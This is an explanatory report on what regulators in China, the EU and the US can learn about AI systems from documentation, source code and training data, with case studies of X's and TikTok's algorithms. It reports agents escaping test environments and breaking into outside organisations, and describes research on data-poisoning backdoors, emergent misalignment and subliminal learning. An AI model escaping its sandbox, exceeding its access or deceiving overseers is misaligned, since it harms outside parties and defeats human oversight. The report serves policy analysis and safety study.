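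In December 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta hadn't protected Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the evidence, including Meta's replies to requests for information, public evidence from outsiders, and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria. Meta had identified the risk in its own filings, and the Commission noted that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. The filings were useful evidence of what Meta knew and failed to do, but they didn't show how its advertising algorithms work.

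### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to keep technical documentation. Developers don't have to file it routinely, but national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for it.

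Annex XI to the Act lists what the documentation must contain:

- the model's architecture, number of parameters (weights), intended tasks, and types of input and output
- how the developer trained it, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model should optimise for
- the type and origin of the training data, how much there was, and how the developer selected and cleaned it
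- the computing power and energy that went into it.

Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and later changes such as fine-tuning. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

This is far more than fits in the 200-character field on China's algorithm form, but it is all outside-the-box access and comes from the developer.

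Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a copyright policy. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) calls the summary requirement procedural because the summary is more useful to regulators than to the authors who might act on it.

Some companies have agreed to submit more information without being asked. The signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under its safety chapter, developers give the AI Office a safety report on a new model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it.

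Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can do so if the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other suitable technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

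An API gives at least black-box access. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so it is less clear whether officials can also get white-box access. The phrase "technical means" seems broad enough to include analysis of a model's internal activity on the company's own computers, but a company could well contest that reading.

The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model.

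An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, gave the AI Office more power over finished products as well as models. The new powers mainly concern AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so they should cover both ChatGPT and the model inside it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the AI Office can inspect premises, make companies keep data, and order them to give access to their systems and explain them. If a company breaks the rules, the Office can also charge it for the cost of the investigation, including staff costs.

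### The first requests to AI companies

The AI Office sent its first known requests for information under these powers to OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October.

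Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents that it judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The published accounts don't mention an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models.

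Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that it doesn't, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did break into real companies. But the agents' developers hadn't meant to run a real-world test, so it isn't clear whether the exemption applies. If it does, the AI Office would have the least power over a model before it goes on the market, when its developers know the least about it.

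The European Commission is still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal investigations as early as December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### High-risk systems

The AI Act's most demanding access rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. They don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendment moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for these uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products like medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

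Companies will then have to register most of these systems in an EU database before selling them or putting them into use. The database will be open to the public, as the online guide *Chapter VIII* explains, although police and migration uses will go in a restricted section. Each entry will briefly describe the system's purpose, the information it uses and its operating logic. The entries will be similar to the public part of China's registry and will probably reveal about as much.

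Article 74 goes much further. It gives national market surveillance authorities, which inspect products, "full access" to a system's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, where they need these for their work. They can get source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have either exhausted the tests and checks based on data and documents or found them insufficient.

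An inspector who suspects that a hiring system marks women down would begin with the documents, the data and tests of the system, and could ask for the code only if these weren't enough to tell. Companies wanted this protection for their trade secrets, but leaving the code until last also suits learned models, whose behaviour mostly isn't written in the code. Inspectors can also use the EU's general product powers to buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

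The Act's clearest provision on weights is in Annex VII, which covers certification. Some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, may need a certificate from an outside body before sale. That body can demand access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", if all other reasonable means of checking have failed. Many certification bodies are private companies, so the strongest right to see inside a model may belong to one of them and not to the regulator.

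### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

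Some material goes only to the state government. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before announcing it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category is especially relevant to the black-box problem, but developers can report only the deception they notice, and they are likely to miss it when it succeeds.

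SB 53 doesn't give the state a right to test a model or see its code, data or weights. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. That maximum is small compared with the EU's fines, at least for companies of this size.

California's AB 2013, which has also applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information, copyrighted work or synthetic data (data generated by AI). Regulators get nothing beyond this public summary. Someone who can only query the finished model would find most of these statements very hard to verify.

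New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like that law, it relies on documents and incident reports. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

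### Federal commitments and proposals

The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without them.

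What the auditors learn about the models will depend on the access each company gives them. A company that hires an auditor to check its procedures could meet the deadline without letting anyone examine a model.

Members of Congress have put forward stronger plans, and none is law. The newsletter Transformer compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stricter state laws in place. They differ in other ways:

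- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which resembles what Chinese officials do with public chatbots.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

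The SAFE AI Act would probably make the biggest difference to what a government can learn. On-site evaluators could watch a model for months, including before its release, and ask the people who trained it about anything odd. Anthropic and OpenAI already host outside evaluators voluntarily, but the companies limit what the evaluators can do and publish. A statute could make access compulsory, though the value of that access would depend on whether evaluators could run their own experiments or only attend meetings.

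### The regimes compared

The table sorts these regimes by type of access. "On request" means that officials have to ask, usually with a stated reason.

| Regime | Documents | Training data | Source code | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | Routine | Dataset names and short descriptions | No sign of it | None beyond using the app | No sign of it |
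| China: public chatbots | Routine, before launch | Records of sources; sample checks | No sign of it | Yes, before launch | No sign of it |
| EU DSA: very large platforms | Yearly risk assessments and audits; more on request | On request, if needed to check compliance | Probably, through powers over "algorithms" | Probably, through the same powers | Unclear |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | On request | Public summary; more detail on request | On request, for an evaluation | On request, for an evaluation | Unclear |
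| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Public registration; the rest on request | Full access on request | Last resort | Yes, through testing | Last resort, for certification bodies |
| California SB 53 | Published plans and reports; risk summaries and incident reports to the state | No | No | No | No |
| California AB 2013 | Data summary only | Public summary | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published plans; incident reports to the state | No | No | No | No |
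| White House accord (voluntary) | Depends on the auditor's terms | Depends on the auditor's terms | Depends on the auditor's terms | Depends on the auditor's terms | Depends on the auditor's terms |

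## What source code and design documents reveal

Chinese officials collect written descriptions of algorithms, and EU officials can demand the source code too. Both the descriptions and the code can be completely accurate without showing what the system will do. How much officials learn from them depends largely on how much of the system's behaviour people wrote by hand and how much the system learned from data.

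### The Weibo formula with numbers

Weibo's filed formula for its "hot search" list multiplies a topic's total popularity by an "interaction rate coefficient". A topic with a total popularity of 240 and a coefficient of 1 would score 240. A topic with a total popularity of 120 would rank higher if its coefficient were 3, with a score of 360, but lower if its coefficient were 1.5, with a score of 180.

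The ranking depends on the coefficient, and the filing doesn't explain how Weibo sets it. If an employee lowered the coefficient by hand to bury a story, the published formula would still be accurate. Sheehan and Du thought that descriptions this general, on their own, would give regulators "no meaningful insights".

This gap is easy to fix in principle. If the coefficient is, say, comments divided by views, an official who knew that could recalculate last week's list and compare it with the one Weibo showed. But a learned model may have no such rule to disclose.

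### One program, two datasets

Here is a complete program, if a crude one, that learns from past borrowers who should get a loan:

```
def train(records):
    weight = 0
    for changed_jobs, repaid in records:
        weight = weight + changed_jobs * repaid
    return weight

def decide(weight, changed_jobs):
    return "approve" if weight * changed_jobs > 0 else "reject"
```

Each record describes one past borrower with two numbers. The first is +1 if the borrower had recently changed jobs and −1 if not. The second is +1 if they repaid the loan and −1 if they didn't. The program multiplies the two numbers and adds the product to the weight, so the weight rises if the borrower had recently changed jobs and repaid, or did neither, and falls otherwise.

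Now suppose two banks run this program, each on its own 80 past borrowers:

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Changed jobs, repaid | 30 | 10 |
| Changed jobs, defaulted | 10 | 30 |
| Stayed, repaid | 10 | 30 |
| Stayed, defaulted | 30 | 10 |
| Learned weight | 30 − 10 − 10 + 30 = +40 | 10 − 30 − 30 + 10 = −40 |
| New applicant who changed jobs | Approve | Reject |
| New applicant who stayed | Reject | Approve |

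Two banks could file identical code and still make opposite decisions about every applicant. A written description such as "assesses applicants on their employment history, based on past repayment" would be true of both banks.

An inspector would still learn from the code that the program uses only job changes, so it doesn't use the applicant's sex or age directly. The code would also show that the program is trained on whether people repaid, rather than on how much profit the bank made on them.

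Real systems have far more inputs and weights, but data matters in much the same way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan (2023) writes that two recommendation models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

### Proofs about programs

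Kroll and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated system to account. They rely partly on the mathematical result that no general procedure can work out what every program will do by reading its code.

No checker can read every loan program and correctly determine whether it would ever reject an applicant. If such a checker existed, someone could write a loan program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite. The program would approve everyone if the checker's answer was yes and reject the first applicant if the answer was no, so the checker would be wrong either way. Alan Turing published an argument of this kind in 1936, and Henry Rice extended it in 1953 to practically any question about what programs do.

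People can still check a particular program, especially if its programmers planned for that. The programmers can state exactly what the program must do, keep its structure simple, and then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. For the loan program above, it would be easy to prove that the decision depends only on job changes and the learned weight. Kroll and colleagues therefore want companies to design systems from the start so that they can prove specific things about them, which is more useful to a regulator than code it has to interpret afterwards.

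It would be a mistake to treat this theorem as the reason nobody can predict a chatbot. A neural network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so in principle someone could try every prompt up to a certain length and write down the answers. The trouble is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (An AI agent that can write and run programs of its own is a different matter, and the theorem does apply to those programs.)

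A proof also needs a precise claim to prove. A lender can build a model so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, and can prove this. Nobody knows how to define "gives sound medical advice" that precisely. The approach in *Accountable Algorithms* therefore suits small models and the ordinary code around large ones. For example, a company could prove that a chatbot's answers always pass through a filter before users see them, but not that the filter catches everything it should.

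### Twitter's 2023 release

Twitter, which became X later that year, published much of the code for its "For You" feed in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the system worked. It gathered about 1,500 posts for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A small model narrowed these down. A larger neural network then predicted how likely the user was to like each remaining post, reply to it, and so on, and the system combined the predictions using weights that Twitter's staff had chosen. (These "weights" are a handful of numbers set by people, unlike the learned weights inside the network.) Writing P for a predicted probability, the score was:

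score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(retweet) + 13.5 × P(reply) + other terms

Ignoring the other terms, a joke that the network gives a 40% chance of a like, 10% of a retweet and 1% of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.135 = 0.435. A question with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 4% of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.61, so it ranks higher even though the user is much less likely to like it. Anyone could now see that Twitter was rewarding conversation.

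Narayanan considered this formula the most important thing Twitter revealed, and the first of its kind from a major platform. He also concluded from it that Twitter apparently didn't reward posts just because people paused over them, which he thought was good because rewarding pauses tends to promote trashy content. He found that the formula gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested", so users could improve their feeds by using it.

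But the formula wasn't in the code. Twitter stored the weights separately because it adjusted them often, so it had to publish them separately. According to Narayanan, Twitter had already changed the weights file once since the release. This may be why *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, while Li and Gao put the figure at 13.5.

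The code boosted posts by people who paid for Twitter Blue, a subscription, multiplying their scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned that this does not mean two to four times the audience. The score affects only where a post ranks. The post's reach then depends on how readers respond, and their responses change later predictions. Only Twitter could know the real effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

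Twitter withheld the trained models and the data to protect users' privacy. It also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because people might use it to evade detection. So outsiders couldn't run the system on a real post to see why it had spread. Some critics called the release dishonest, as Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*. That seems too harsh, given how much people have since done with the released code.

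In the most ambitious work, Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking system from the published design and trained their own version of the network on posts about the 2024 US election. They then simulated how posts would spread to test whether the design helps those that link to unreliable sources. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes on posts linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46% on posts linking to reliable ones. Because the formula adds everything up, a post can make up for a lack of replies with many expected likes and retweets.

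Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and about three-quarters of them made the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources worse. They got better results by changing the form of the formula so that a post gets its full score only if the network predicts enough replies and quotes.

A regulator would welcome a finding like that, and it came from a published design and outside data. But Li and Gao trained their own network, so the finding is about the design, and they can't say how much Twitter's actual network helped unreliable sources.

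### X's code since 2025

In September 2025 X updated the same repository, adding code that uses Grok to label posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the result, which runs to about 615,000 lines. Nobody can sensibly read that from beginning to end. They started from the feed that users see and traced each decision back through the code until they either found its source or hit a dead end. (They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help with the tracing and verified every claim about the code themselves.)

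They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The feed drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X actually uses | Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have their scores cut, by default to 75% |
| Interface only | That the code asks another system for an answer | Grok's label for whether a post is spam |
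| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to be recommended |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something that X didn't publish. The missing items include the ranking models, Grok's instructions and the real values of 30 ranking weights, which are all zero in the published code. As published, the code would give every post a base score of zero.

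The released code can answer some questions about X's recommendations. One of Grok's labels classifies posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that uses it. However, the code can log how many posts of each kind X has shown each user, and the researchers couldn't tell what happens to those logs.

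They also found that the paid boost from 2023 had been removed or remained only in code that no longer runs. The ranking model now uses whether an author has paid as an input, which may or may not favour those who have. The repository contains a lot of unused code, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist, so a careless inspector could easily accuse X of something it no longer does.

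In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X claimed in the documentation that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A Grok-based model called Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how they will respond to each new post. The system still combines these predictions in a weighted sum, but much more of its behaviour is now learned.

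This makes the code less revealing. In 2023 a reader could find the line that multiplied a subscriber's score by four, but if Phoenix has learned to favour angry posts or a particular kind of account, no line of code will show it.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called X's January release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and said that using it for auditing or oversight was "not really possible at all". The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that the ranking weights appeared to be missing. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* was slightly more favorable, because X had disclosed more than other social networks and people could at least understand the basic architecture.

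X filled some of the gaps on 13 August 2026, when it added the working weights and the code that filters posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, wrote that the feed was no longer an almost complete black box and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. The release also includes the filters for problematic content, as Pensler described in *Auf GitHub*. But it still lacked Phoenix's trained weights, the instructions for the labelling system and several cut-offs, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous online guide. So outsiders know how much weight X gives a predicted reply, but they can't work out the probability Phoenix assigns to one.

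Even the published weights are hard to interpret without a simulation. X had cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5. In the earlier example, that change alone would swap the two posts, with the joke scoring 0.35 and the question 0.27. But when Li and Gao put X's new weights into their simulation, the order of posts barely changed (its correlation with the old order was 0.995), and the advantage of unreliable sources barely changed either. Presumably posts that attract likes usually attract replies as well.

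It isn't obvious which repository to read. Bekavac and Mayer studied the older one partly because X's help pages still referred to it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July 2026 to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matches the code X runs.

### Oracle's review of TikTok

X chose what to publish, but TikTok had to offer more. TikTok was then wholly owned by ByteDance, a Chinese company, and the US government feared that China could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they watch. In response, TikTok proposed that Oracle, an American software company, inspect its source code. Oracle began the work in 2022.

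In 2024 the US Justice Department told a federal appeals court that TikTok's source code ran to some two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. TikTok's engineers were meanwhile changing the code every day. The government didn't accept Oracle's review as a safeguard, and the court upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see it banned.

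Oracle's review was meant to answer some questions that an inspector can settle by reading code. Programmers write the instructions that send data to a server, so an inspector can look for any that send it to Beijing. It is harder to establish whether the feed plays down videos on a political subject. An engineer could have written a rule to do this, which an inspector might find, but the recommendation model could also have learned to do it from its training data.

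In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, hold 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud, and have Oracle help review the source code continuously. Retraining is a sensible remedy only because the feed's behaviour depends on the data as well as the code. Oracle is now checking a business it partly owns, and it doesn't appear to have published anything about how the feed ranks videos.

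### What documents can settle

Cofone and Strandburg, who think people exaggerate how inscrutable algorithms are, make the best case for disclosure despite all this. They would have companies disclose a model's objective, training data, main design choices, and error rates.

They also think the usual excuses for secrecy are weak here. Companies often warn that people will game a system if they know how it works, but this is a serious danger only if the model relies on a poor stand-in for what it is supposed to measure and applicants can easily change that stand-in without becoming more deserving. A loan applicant can't change the model's objective or training data, which the designer controls, and can't do much about their own age. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold a model's error rates, because a competitor can't copy the model from them.

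Cofone and Strandburg would use error rates to decide when the law should presume that more disclosure is needed. Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns down 5% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 15% in another. The lender would then have to justify the difference or disclose more, and no one would need to follow the model's calculations to apply this rule.

A lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, which complicates measuring its error rate. The alarm is less helpful for a chatbot, whose error rate depends on what people ask it. Error rates come from running the model, so they are evidence of how it behaves, while the other items on the list, such as an objective or a design choice, are evidence of how the company made it. If the company does the measuring, a regulator also has to trust its figures.

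Code and design documents alone can still settle several questions, or come close:

- What is the system optimising? X's ranking weights show how much it values a reply compared with a like. For a language model, the documents can show what behaviour the company rewarded in training.
- Does it use a forbidden input? If the complete code never passes an applicant's sex to the model, the model isn't reading that field. It may still pick up sex from other information, such as a gap in employment or the name of a women's college, so this answer is only half of what an anti-discrimination agency wants.
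- Which rules did people write by hand? These include age limits on posts, cut-off scores, lists of blocked words and boosts for paying customers. An inspector can read them directly and ask who approved them.
- Does a safeguard exist? The code can show that a filter is there and at what point it runs, though someone has to test whether it works.

Investigators may also need the code after something has gone wrong. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues write that source code may add little to a general explanation of how an algorithm works, but that a court investigating an accident would probably require it, along with the training and testing data. For example, if a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the code could show that the software discarded a correct warning from the model, or that the model never produced one. In the second case,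 investigators would have to examine the model's training data.

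## What training data reveals

A company can disclose its training data by posting a one-paragraph summary on its website or by handing over every file. So far, lawmakers have mostly asked for something closer to the summary. But even an official who had read every file often couldn't predict how the model will behave.

### Levels of data transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* distinguishes five levels of disclosure. Here they are, each with a question about books that it could answer:

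| Level | What the company provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | The data's size, sources and cleaning, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material | Did the company train on books? |
| Supply-chain description | Who collected, labelled, sold or licensed the data, and on what terms | Did it pay for them? |
| Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular item is in the data | Did it use my novel? |
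| Subset access | A sample, or some other part of the data | What are the books like? |
| Full access | Everything the company used in training, validation and testing | Which books appear more than once? |

Even with membership access, it can be hard to tell whether the training data includes a particular book. A whole novel is easy to search for, but a single sentence from it may also appear in reviews, so finding that sentence wouldn't prove that the company had the book. A search for exact matches could also miss a copy with different punctuation.

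Laws often require a lower level of disclosure than their aims need, a mismatch that *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* calls the "specification gap". For example, a woman may want to know whether a chatbot's developer trained on her personal data. California's AB 2013 makes the developer say whether its datasets include personal information. The answer will be yes for almost any model trained on web pages, so it won't help her find out whether her own data was used. If she asks the chatbot about herself and it recites her old blog posts, they were probably in the data. If it doesn't, she still can't be sure, because a model can memorise text without ever reproducing it. She needs membership access, which would let her check whether specific data was used, but no current policy mandates it. Once the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply, they will let inspectors, but not the woman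 herself, search some systems' data for her name.

A regulator needs a large random sample or the full data to tell whether a dataset represents the population. But even with full access to the data, it has to test the model to find out whether the model is biased, because a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For example, a developer can make up for a shortage of examples from one group by giving them extra weight in training.

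### What a random sample can find

China's standard for generative AI requires more than a description of the data. An assessor reads at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, which is a good way to find common problems. If 5% of the items are bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad ones (4,000 × 0.05), usually between about 173 and 227. A sample can pass with at most 160, so this dataset would fail more than 99% of the time.

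Rare problems are another matter. Suppose that 250 documents in a billion are dangerous. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

For a 95% chance of seeing even one, the assessor would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that is roughly a hundred years of full-time work.

The standard's software check, at the minimum of 10% of the data, would cover about 25 of the 250 documents. But the software looks for things like pornography and incitement, and might not flag these documents. Even if it flagged all 25, the dataset would pass, because the standard allows 2% of the checked items to be bad, which is two million out of 100 million.

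Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that as few as 250 documents can teach a language model a hidden behavior. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that were meant to teach the model a backdoor, which would make it write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

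Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough for every model size tested. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

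Writing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Anthropic cautions that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also found that a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean data.

Full access to the data helps a lot once someone has a suspicion. An official who knew the trigger phrase could find all 250 documents with a text search, and auditors have found a model's hidden objective partly by searching its training data. Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers must choose their documents before the defender inspects the data, but this is true only if the defender has some idea what to look for.

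### Emergent misalignment

Backdoors are hard to find because the documents that cause them are rare. But sometimes every document in the dataset is relevant, and the model's behaviour still surprises an inspector who has read them all.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash.

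An official with full access to those 6,000 examples would have found insecure code and predicted, quite reasonably, a model that writes insecure code.

The effect also depends on context that is easy to overlook. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The two datasets were nearly identical, and "Python code with security flaws" would accurately describe either one.

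Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with right or wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment whichever field they came from, while training on the right answers didn't. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are harder for inspectors to spot.

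To test which features of the data matter, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Earlier researchers had already filtered out anything overtly harmful. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same fields.

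The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same internal features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had turned it into questions and answers. So an inspector who sorted documents by subject would worry about the villain stories and might approve the medical advice.

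According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased misalignment. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

This should not be overstated, because these researchers set out to cause misalignment, and Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused it only under certain conditions. They also removed it with as few as 200 examples of good behaviour. This is reassuring for developers, but it makes a regulator's job harder. A filing that described the 6,000 insecure examples but omitted the 200 good ones would cover almost 97% of the fine-tuning data and still wrongly suggest that the model was misaligned.

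The measurements are also unreliable. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use from a few to about fifty questions, and that the results change with the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour and applied it to eight models and 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

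Researchers don't yet know why narrow data has such broad effects. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model picked up from its original training data. Another is that the model responds to the intent the data implies, which would fit the security-course result. Other explanations involve the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another.

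Without a settled explanation, nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour from its dataset. Some prediction may still be possible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But measuring that activity requires the model as well as the data.

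### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least see that something is wrong with the data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
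2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, until they have 10,000 clean examples.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on these numbers without the instruction.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

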